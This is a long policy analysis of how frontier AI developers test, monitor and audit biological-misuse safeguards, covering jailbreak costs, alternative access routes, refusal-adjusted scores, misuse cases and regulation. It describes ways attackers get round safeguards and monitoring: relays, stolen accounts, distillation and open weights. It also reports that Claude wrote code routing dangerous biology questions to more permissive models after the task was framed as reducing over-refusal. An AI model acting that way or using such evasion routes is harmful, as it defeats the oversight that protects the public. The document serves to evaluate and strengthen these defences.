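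A test that could tell them apart would have adaptive attackers with different levels of skill try to break the safeguards on current products, using ordinary accounts. Biologists would then mark the answers against what the same people could find on the web. Outsiders could do most of this without the developers' help, but they would need the developers to say afterwards whether monitoring had detected them.

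Better testing also can't close the gap between companies. Someone whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can try Grok or Gemini instead. The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI cover chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal chemical jailbreak would cost $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

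## Other routes to the model and monitoring after release

An attacker whom one company refuses may not need to switch to a rival, because the company often offers the same model, or an older related one with weaker safeguards, by another route. Every result in a system card or an outside test applies only to the route the testers used, so an assessor has to ask about the other routes separately.

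| Route | How protection can differ from the tested product |
|---|---|
| Consumer app | A user whose question the filters block may get an older or weaker model instead |
| Programming interface (API) | The customer writes the system prompt, and the developer may have agreed to keep no record of conversations |
| Cloud resale | Another company runs the service, so the developer has to confirm that its classifiers work there too |
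| Trusted access | The model refuses less, and the developer checks who the user is |
| Older models still on sale | Safeguards are often weaker, and usually so are the model's abilities |
| Downloadable weights | Only protections built into the model by training remain, and users can alter those |

People also resell access without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes relays, services that pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts the relay controls. One relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers behind what looked like a single user. This mixing weakens reviews that look for a suspicious pattern in one person's questions. Another reseller used a "zero data retention" service, in which the provider keeps no copy of the exchanges. A classifier can still check such an exchange as it happens, but staff can't review it later.

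Two people using the same route to the model can also get different treatment. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This precaution is sensible but complicates testing, because a tester who sends hundreds of dangerous questions from one account might be flagged and would then be testing stricter safeguards than a new user faces.

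### GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-Rosalind-6 uses Astra's weights unchanged, so comparing the two shows unusually clearly how much a result depends on the route used to access the model. The previous version was less useful for this comparison because OpenAI had trained it further from GPT-5.5, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Infobae reports that Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on biological risk, compared with 1.8% for Rosalind-5.5, which it replaced, and 29.2% for Astra.

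OpenAI runs the model 32 times on each of the set's 60 questions and takes the most common response. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, where "refused" means refusal was the most common response.

| | Right | Refused | Wrong | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 16 | 6 | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 47 | 4 | 9 | 78.3% | 85.0% |

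OpenAI counts the four refused questions as correct, which raises Rosalind's score from 47 out of 60 (78.3%) to 51 out of 60 (85.0%). This increase of 6.7 percentage points is smaller than the 9.4% refusal rate, presumably because the model also refused some other questions in a minority of its 32 attempts.

The adjusted score counts every refused question as correct, so it is an upper limit. Without this adjustment, a developer could push a model below the 80% threshold for High just by training it to refuse more. Astra's unadjusted score is well below that threshold, but Rosalind's is only one question away.

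That assumption hardly affects the conclusion for Rosalind, which would reach 80% with a correct answer to just one of the four questions it refused. Astra would need correct answers to ten of the 16 it refused. The comparison also suggests that Astra's adjusted score is a little too high. Astra's 90.0% and Rosalind's 85.0% should be about equal if both measure the knowledge in the weights. But Rosalind got nine questions wrong and Astra only six, so Astra probably received credit for some refused questions that it would have answered wrongly.

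Testers can avoid this guesswork if the developer gives them a model that doesn't refuse. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version with the filters off and no trained refusals, so its score on a biology test needs no adjustment.

### What replaces the refusals

OpenAI gives access to its Rosalind model only to organisations it approves. An applicant must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and adequate governance and access controls. OpenAI also verifies applicants from outside government and checks their compliance. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

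The customer is then responsible for some of the safeguards. It must limit the model to authorised users and have a qualified person review the output before it informs an experiment, a publication or a major decision. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists both "trust-based access" and the model's own behaviour as safeguards. Rosalind still refuses to help make biological weapons.

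OpenAI has also limited the routes to Rosalind. It isn't available in the ordinary chat section of ChatGPT or on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, and customers need separate approval to use it through the API. This leaves fewer configurations in which a safeguard could be missing.

Eligibility for GPT-Rosalind has widened quickly. When the model launched in April 2026, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. By September, OpenAI was offering it to eligible organisations worldwide (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*). In October, OpenAI added sponsored access for academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*), and it has a similar programme for developers of biodefence tools. Rosalind-6 didn't change who was eligible.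 Each new customer adds accounts that someone could steal and employees who could misuse their access.

Vetting should stop most of the novices the High level describes, because a lone amateur can't easily pass as a research institution with a credible project. It's less well suited to stopping the expert team the Critical level describes, because a state laboratory may have real scientists, a real public-health mission and a project that looks like ordinary research. The customer's own review of results also wouldn't help much if the customer were the threat.

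### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic similarly divides its leading model into Fable and Mythos, but Mythos is a general model, while Rosalind is a product for biology and drug development. Since Fable and Mythos of the same version have identical weights, Anthropic's judgement that those weights fall short of CB-2 applies to both. Test results for one model's safeguards don't apply to the other. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it didn't test Mythos 5. Because Mythos 5 has looser biology safeguards, an attacker who can't get past Fable's filters has a good reason to look for a stolen Mythos account.

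A government can also close a route to a model very quickly. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after their release, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that Fable had been unavailable for two weeks by 26 June, although Anthropic had pitched it as a safer version of Mythos. The government's concern was cybersecurity, but biologists lost access too. Anyone who switched to an older Claude model or a rival's model was then subject to different biology safeguards.

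Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, so misusers had far less time to try it than they had with older models.

### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. Classifiers, access rules, monitoring and account bans normally operate on the developer's service, so a downloaded copy has none of them. The developer also can't fix a jailbreak in copies people have already downloaded. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain, but anyone with the weights can try to undo them by fine-tuning.

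That may not be necessary, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answers most risky questions without modification, and a simple jailbreak used by NBC News nearly always worked on two downloadable OpenAI models.

OpenAI released those two models as gpt-oss in August 2025, and its defence of them is among the more careful justifications for publishing weights. The company assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, so it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and at most slightly better at biology than other downloadable models.

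OpenAI was right to test the model without its safeguards, because attackers can use it that way. But its argument that the model is below the High capability threshold works only as long as tests can rule out High capability, and OpenAI has been unable to do that for its leading models since July 2025.

Comparing a new model with other downloadable models can hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each add two points to a biology score, each looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, but together they add 20 points. None of the developers could easily tell that its own release was the one to withhold.

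Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in biology may be longer, especially if developers filter their training data. Even with a one-year gap, an open model would have matched ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High, by July 2026. Safeguards on a closed model therefore protect for a limited time, perhaps only months, before people can get similar abilities without them.

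Developers can shorten the gap by *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It attributes the largest campaign, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could help people achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. Those exchanges would have contained little for the biology classifiers to block, and the new model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

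Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi's refusals through the affected service during that time may have been measuring Claude's.

### The five cases in Anthropic's threat report

Once a model is on sale, monitoring provides evidence about its actual users. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biology cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but prevents outsiders from checking its interpretation of the cases.

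| Case | Response of the safeguards | How late Anthropic acted | Were authorities told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | The classifier blocked it | Investigated after the block, in May 2026 | Yes |
| Bird flu research | The classifiers confined it to Anthropic's weakest models | After several weeks and thousands of messages | No specific statement |
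| Grant application on poxviruses | No block; Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it | After the draft, which took about an hour | No specific statement |
| Design of compounds based on venoms | Largely no block | Ban in May 2026; start not given | No specific statement |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Largely no block | Ban in May 2026, after Claude had helped with progress reports | No specific statement |

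Anthropic says in general terms that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but the first case is the only one in which it specifically says it did so.

That case also shows that a ban may achieve little. The blocked application came from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays, and warned governments and other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

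Within weeks, the operator was using new identities to develop a version that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The software test failed if a dangerous question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the job as reducing over-refusal. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

Anthropic takes the bird flu case as evidence that its classifiers work, since they forced the researcher onto Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. It describes the uplift as limited and mainly clerical. The classifiers probably reduced the help the researcher could get, but the researcher also used Claude to design studies, interpret results and decide which experiments to prioritise, which seems like more than clerical help. An older model isn't necessarily safe to leave available to an expert, who can recognise its mistakes and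 use the rest of its output.

The classifier let the two toxin projects through by design, because Anthropic built it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. In these projects, skilled researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. No classifier can reliably determine from a technical question which use someone intends. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on their institutions and some data retention.

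The cases support the first half of that conclusion, that content filters aren't enough, better than the second. Several of these researchers appeared to have institutional backing or state funding, so a trusted access programme would have to judge what an institution is doing as well as whether it exists. Anthropic can reject an application because it comes from a country the company doesn't serve, but a similar project in a supported country would be a harder decision.

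The five cases are also an incomplete count. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic considers this evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, but not that Claude is about to help someone cause a biological attack.

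### The ChatGPT users who asked about weapons

The users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation seem more like the novices described in the lower thresholds. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer.

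The Decoder adds that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. OpenAI may have had new evidence that the model was less capable than it had feared. Without it, the decision would be hard to reconcile with its policy of applying safeguards as a precaution.

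OpenAI suspended the accounts only after some users had received step-by-step guides, and it didn't notify the authorities, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had said it might inform the police in extreme cases, so it presumably didn't consider any of these cases extreme enough.

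OpenAI had made a similar choice outside biology. In June 2025, its systems flagged an account for possible violent misuse, and it banned the user without referring her to the police. Canadian police later alleged that she had killed eight people in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The case shows that a ban stops a company from monitoring a user but doesn't stop whatever the user is planning, though one case isn't enough to tell how often a referral would prevent violence.

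Most people who ask a chatbot about poison are probably curious, writing fiction or testing its limits. Automatically reporting them all could seriously harm innocent people and overwhelm the police with false alarms. These concerns are weaker when there are only hundreds of users and employees have already identified some who received usable instructions. Losing an account is a minor obstacle for someone who already has the instructions. At half an hour each, specialists could review 500 users in 250 hours and refer to the police only those who showed signs of a real plan.

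The two companies' cases don't show which has more misuse. Anthropic chose five notable cases to publish, while the Journal's reporters uncovered what happened at OpenAI. A company would also have no cases to report if it never looked for misuse.

### Why detected cases can't reveal the missed ones

Suppose *N* people misuse a model for biology and monitoring catches a share *d* of them. The developer sees only the result:

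detected cases = d × N

Five detected cases could mean that there were five misusers and monitoring caught them all, or that there were 500 and it missed 99%. Likewise, an increase in detections could come from more misuse or from better monitoring.

Monitoring also catches a biased sample of users. In all five of Anthropic's cases, users were evading its access controls, and the company banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country, on an ordinary subscription, would have given the company fewer reasons to investigate. Stronger safeguards can also reduce detections without reducing misuse. When the platform in the first case began sending dangerous questions to other models, Anthropic could no longer see those questions.

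Comparing the cases found by two detection methods can give a rough estimate of the total number of misusers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists several sources of cases, including detection tools and intelligence partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools find 20 misusers, partners find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The tools find two-thirds of the misusers the partners find. If they also find two-thirds of the other misusers, the total is about 20 ÷ ⅔, or 30.

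This estimate is reliable only if the two methods are independent. In practice, both methods find careless users more easily and may miss the most careful attackers, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small.

A developer can measure the miss rate directly only if it knows how many cases there are to find. It could hire biologists to pursue harmless stand-in projects through ordinary accounts for several weeks, without telling the staff who review those accounts. If it hired 30 biologists and the staff caught them all, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, and it could be much higher for attackers who were more careful than the biologists. OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT agent was an easy version of this test because the attackers were conspicuous. The GAO's covert tests were more realistic, and no company suspended an investigator until the tests were over.

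## Who audits the safeguards, and what the law requires

Someone judging a check on a developer's biological safeguards can ask who chose and paid the evaluator, how much the evaluator could see, and whether the evaluator tested the version the public uses. They can also ask whether the developer could cut parts of the report, and what would have happened if the safeguards had failed the test.

Few checks do well on all five. A tester who can switch off individual layers and read the classifiers' scores is less likely to miss a weakness or to mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one. But developers give such access only to people they trust, because a careless tester could leak a jailbreak or dangerous biological information. The GAO's investigators, by contrast, were fully independent but could use the products only as customers.

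Control over publication can matter as much as access. Suppose a developer hires five testers, and each has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw in its model. If the developer can choose which reports to publish, the chance that it has at least one clean report is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If it has to publish all five, the chance that every report is clean is about 3%.

### Developers' own boards

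Insiders have the best access and can stop a release, but they are the least independent. After Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, the company sends it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the internal feedback, so directors can see where staff disagreed. Many employees can also read the unredacted report and object.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to deploy models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives reports of possible violations, jobs that an auditor would normally separate. An employee who thinks a release violated the policy could have to report it to the person who approved the release. Anthropic reduced this problem somewhat in early 2026 by adding more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

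Internal review also can't catch a gap that nobody at the company has noticed. Anthropic reviewed its February 2026 Risk Report internally while the biological classifiers were off for contractors. By August, according to Constantin, the gap had affected 133 million exchanges. Directors can question a report's reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover a missing filter on a route its writers forgot.

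Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of autonomy risks. An AI reviewer may well find errors in a long argument, but Claude is also the product under review, so its approval does little to make the assessment independent.

### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

SecureBio, whose tests of OpenAI's models are cited throughout the evidence above, has published rules for its own work. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations.

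SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no payment from others. It discloses which applies and never takes funding that depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still choose another assessor next time. That threat is less serious because SecureBio has other clients. SecureBio (2026) announced a contract to develop biological evaluations for the European Commission, its second large government contract after one from CAISI in the United States.

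SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, including its tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without filters or refusal training. If the developer provides too little access for a sound judgement, SecureBio promises to say so publicly.

A developer can review SecureBio's report before publication and identify confidential business information, but it may not remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone build a weapon, and states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company can't quote a finding out of context.

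Two qualifications weaken this a little. SecureBio publishes results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides when that is. It also judges whether it has followed the standard, which it helped write. It would be useful for an outside body to audit the evaluators.

SecureBio also tries to stop developers from preparing for the test. It keeps a set of questions hidden, and it puts unique marker text in its files so that it can tell if the questions have leaked into public data. Developers receive only summary scores, so they can't easily tell which questions to train on.

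None of these rules requires a developer to act on a bad result. OpenAI fixed the weak refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could have released the model without fixing them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that companies often decide what outsiders may test and that nobody has to ensure that companies act on the findings.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, treats third-party assessments as an optional supplement to internal teams' work. It recommends them "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims or add expertise, and notes that they can cover safeguards as well as capabilities. But if the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, it can skip one when it expects a bad result.

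### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI don't depend on developers for their income, and they can use classified knowledge of real threats, but they have mostly relied on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that both institutes used to test ChatGPT agent, and it published its own account of the results. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee that the tester chooses the test or reports the findings.

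What governments should publish is partly an open question. The UK institute (UK AISI) has publicised an essay by its Canadian counterpart arguing that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive questions and jailbreaks. Method would include the number of hours human testers spent, which OpenAI left out of the GPT-6 Astra card.

A French institute's essay in the same series advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test could affect. This is good advice for biology, where a careful test can take months. Researchers may still learn from a safeguard test that is finished after launch or leads to no decision, but it doesn't protect anyone until someone acts on the results.

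Governments and companies also draw on the same small group of specialists. The Commission's contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI that includes SecureBio and GovAI. FAR.AI had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI before ranking four developers' models on its leaderboard. These organisations are good choices because few others can do the work. But if they all overlook the same kind of attack, a company's private test and a regulator's test could both miss it.

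### The external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has written the most detailed rules for outside review of its safety claims. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and nobody involved in the review can have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like it. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

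The reviewers get the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They have 30 days to comment on its evidence and reasoning, and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. On redaction, these terms are about as strong as SecureBio's rule.

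The main weakness is that the review is rarely compulsory. Anthropic must arrange one only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. A model that crossed CB-2 would not trigger a review by itself, nor would a heavily redacted biology section if the model fell short of the AI research threshold.

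The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill that gap by requesting an external review, which it has been able to do since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026. In the current version, it can request a review of a whole Risk Report or particular sections, so it could ask for a review of biology alone. Anthropic gave the trust its veto over reviewers and a right to regular briefings in the same update. However, a review the trust requests may be private, in which case the public might never learn that it took place.

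The review also has limited consequences. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and by then the models it covers may have been on sale for months. Anthropic doesn't have to follow the reviewers' recommendations. It hopes the public and its employees will take their judgements seriously, and it describes the arrangement as an experiment.

The experiment has already produced criticism. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about automated research and development, using additional unpublished material from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to reflect them. METR still directs readers to the original review because it describes the report as Anthropic first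 submitted it. This is good practice, since a company could otherwise fix its argument after the review and appear never to have needed the correction.

In a separate review, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Neither METR review covered biology.

Biology has had at least some outside scrutiny. SecureBio has published a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, describing how an assessor could see all the non-public data behind a risk decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Such a review is valuable for judging whether Anthropic's argument fits its evidence, but it doesn't involve attacking the classifiers, which Anthropic's policy doesn't require any reviewer to do. A reviewer who only reads the evidence would probably miss a weakness that Anthropic's own testers had missed.

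Outside review has also been uneven from one model to the next. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although before release it gave outsiders a nearly final version to check for other dangers, such as risks from the model's autonomy. Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2 depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The conclusion may well be right, but when so much depends on a few people's opinions, a second group of experts is more useful than another automated test.

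### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government intervened after an unfavourable test raised doubts about a model's safeguards, and the intervention damaged the developer. The test concerned cybersecurity, but this is the clearest case so far of a government acting on such doubts.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two models shared the same weights, so releasing Fable widely was safe only if its safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials came to fear that the safeguards would fail, and that Friday the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban even covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so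 it shut off both models for everyone.

The evidence came from Amazon. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable to help with cyberattacks. Reporters could not establish whether the government had asked for the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the order to Anthropic, which reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

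Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

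If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only help they could already get from another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, with a product offline and its reputation at stake. Most public details of the dispute come from the company or unnamed sources, so it isn't clear how much of Anthropic's argument the officials accepted.

Anthropic settled the dispute with a narrow fix, a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to SecureBio, the department can reimpose the controls.

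Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't say how long they tested, what attacks they used, or how often those attacks succeeded. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why the model had to stay offline until there was a new filter. Blocking one known technique is also weak evidence that the safeguards would block the next one.

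Judged by the five questions, this was a strange audit. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so Anthropic's rules would bar it from reviewing a Risk Report. To its credit, Amazon had tested the public product, but it hadn't published a method that others could check. Yet its finding led to a leading model being taken offline worldwide within days of launch, while METR's published criticism of a Risk Report led only to changes in the text.

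### What the episode changed

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release. The company also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for tests. These promises could easily cover biology, but they are voluntary, and the government has not set a result that a model must achieve.

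The company also proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people can find it. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, but most of it would transfer well to biology. For example, a jailbreak that works for every stage of making a weapon and is already on a public forum is far more urgent than one that took a specialist a week to find and answers a single question.

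The proposal counts weaker AI models as existing tools, so a jailbreak would score low if a rival's unprotected model gave the same help. Each new unprotected model could then lower the scores of jailbreaks on other developers' models. A biological version of the scale could avoid this problem by using the fixed 2023 baseline from CB-2.

Anthropic also explained why some successful bypasses do little harm. It sets its cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A small jailbreak may get through the margin without reaching anything dangerous. If the biology classifiers work similarly, Anthropic could have shrunk their margin when it cut biology blocks by about 85%, unless the retrained classifier is much better at telling innocent requests from dangerous ones.

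SecureBio worries that officials would improvise again if the next alarm were about biology. Testers can check a cyber capability on a computer and often see its effects within hours. To judge how serious a bypass of a biological safeguard was, officials would need to know whether the model's answers were correct and whether the person asking could use them in a laboratory. They couldn't determine that in 90 minutes, so they would have to choose between shutting down a useful model and leaving a dangerous one available.

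### European law

European law comes closest to requiring robustness tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which they attack their own models. Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and they agree to use safeguards robust enough against pressure such as jailbreaking. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

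Those promises still leave a lot to interpretation. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. It also doesn't specify how many hours safeguards must withstand attack. A developer could have its own staff run a short test, then argue to the regulator that this fulfilled its duty to attack its own model.

In Europe, by contrast, developers answer to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FAR.AI consortium's biological evaluations are meant to help the Commission carry out the AI Act. The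 Commission can test a model's safeguards by attacking them, but it isn't required to do so for every model.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and how it uses outside evaluators to assess those risks and its safeguards. When the developer releases a model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

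SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could be the law's most useful provision for biological safeguards. A developer that knowingly claimed its classifiers covered all traffic when they didn't could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The state would first have to discover that the claim was false, and an honest mistake might be excused.

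Anthropic handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically breach the framework that California enforces. A misleading public statement about the policy could still be illegal.

Two other California bills concern who audits or certifies AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in court. Each body's standards would have determined whether anyone tested the safeguards by attacking them. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. It could make auditors more independent, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one to test biological safeguards.

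New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, keep to it and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law includes a general requirement that developers have outsiders test their safeguards by attacking them.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. The audits appear to check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so how much they reveal about robustness will depend on what the framework promises. An auditor could check a promise to "run a red-teaming exercise before release" by comparing dates. To check Anthropic's promise about the robustness of its classifiers, an auditor would need to attack them or see good evidence from someone who had. A law like this makes audits easier for developers whose promises are vague.

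Virginia has only begun to study the idea. SecureBio reports that legislation there told a state commission to examine a system in which developers voluntarily submit their models to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix what the testers find. Developers would then finally face a consequence for a bad result. The legal protection would have to depend on a demanding test, though, or developers could get it by passing a weak one.

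Federal law could also remove some of these state duties. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very difficult for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. thezvi found the draft stronger than a related proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts it would be better than no bill. Depending on its final wording, such a law could replace Illinois's audits before they start.

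### The accord and the pledges of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have much better access than a tester who gets an early model for three weeks. They could check, for example, whether the biological classifiers run on contractors' exchanges as well as on the public product. But people who spend months inside a company may come to depend on its goodwill, so the agreement needs to protect their right to publish unfavorable findings.

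On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. An external auditor might test the safeguards by attacking them, but could instead check, as financial auditors often do, that the company followed its stated procedures.

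The table compares the laws, bills and pledges on that point.

| Measure | Who does the checking | Must anyone test robustness under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer and, under the code, usually outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | Yes, the developer must, but with no fixed pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | The state can penalise violations | No; the developer must publish a framework and follow it |
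| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | Private certifying bodies | Only if a body's standards include it |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 text) | The state keeps a register of auditors | No; it regulates auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state can penalise violations | No; the developer must publish a framework and follow it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Apparently only if the developer's framework makes it necessary |
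| White House accord | An external auditor | No binding duty |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No binding duty |

In its own policy, Anthropic describes stronger oversight than any of the American measures provide. It wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers. They would decide which companies have to argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In Europe, the Commission currently comes closest to that role. In the United States, developers still make the argument and usually judge it themselves, although the government showed with Fable 5 that it can overrule a developer without warning.

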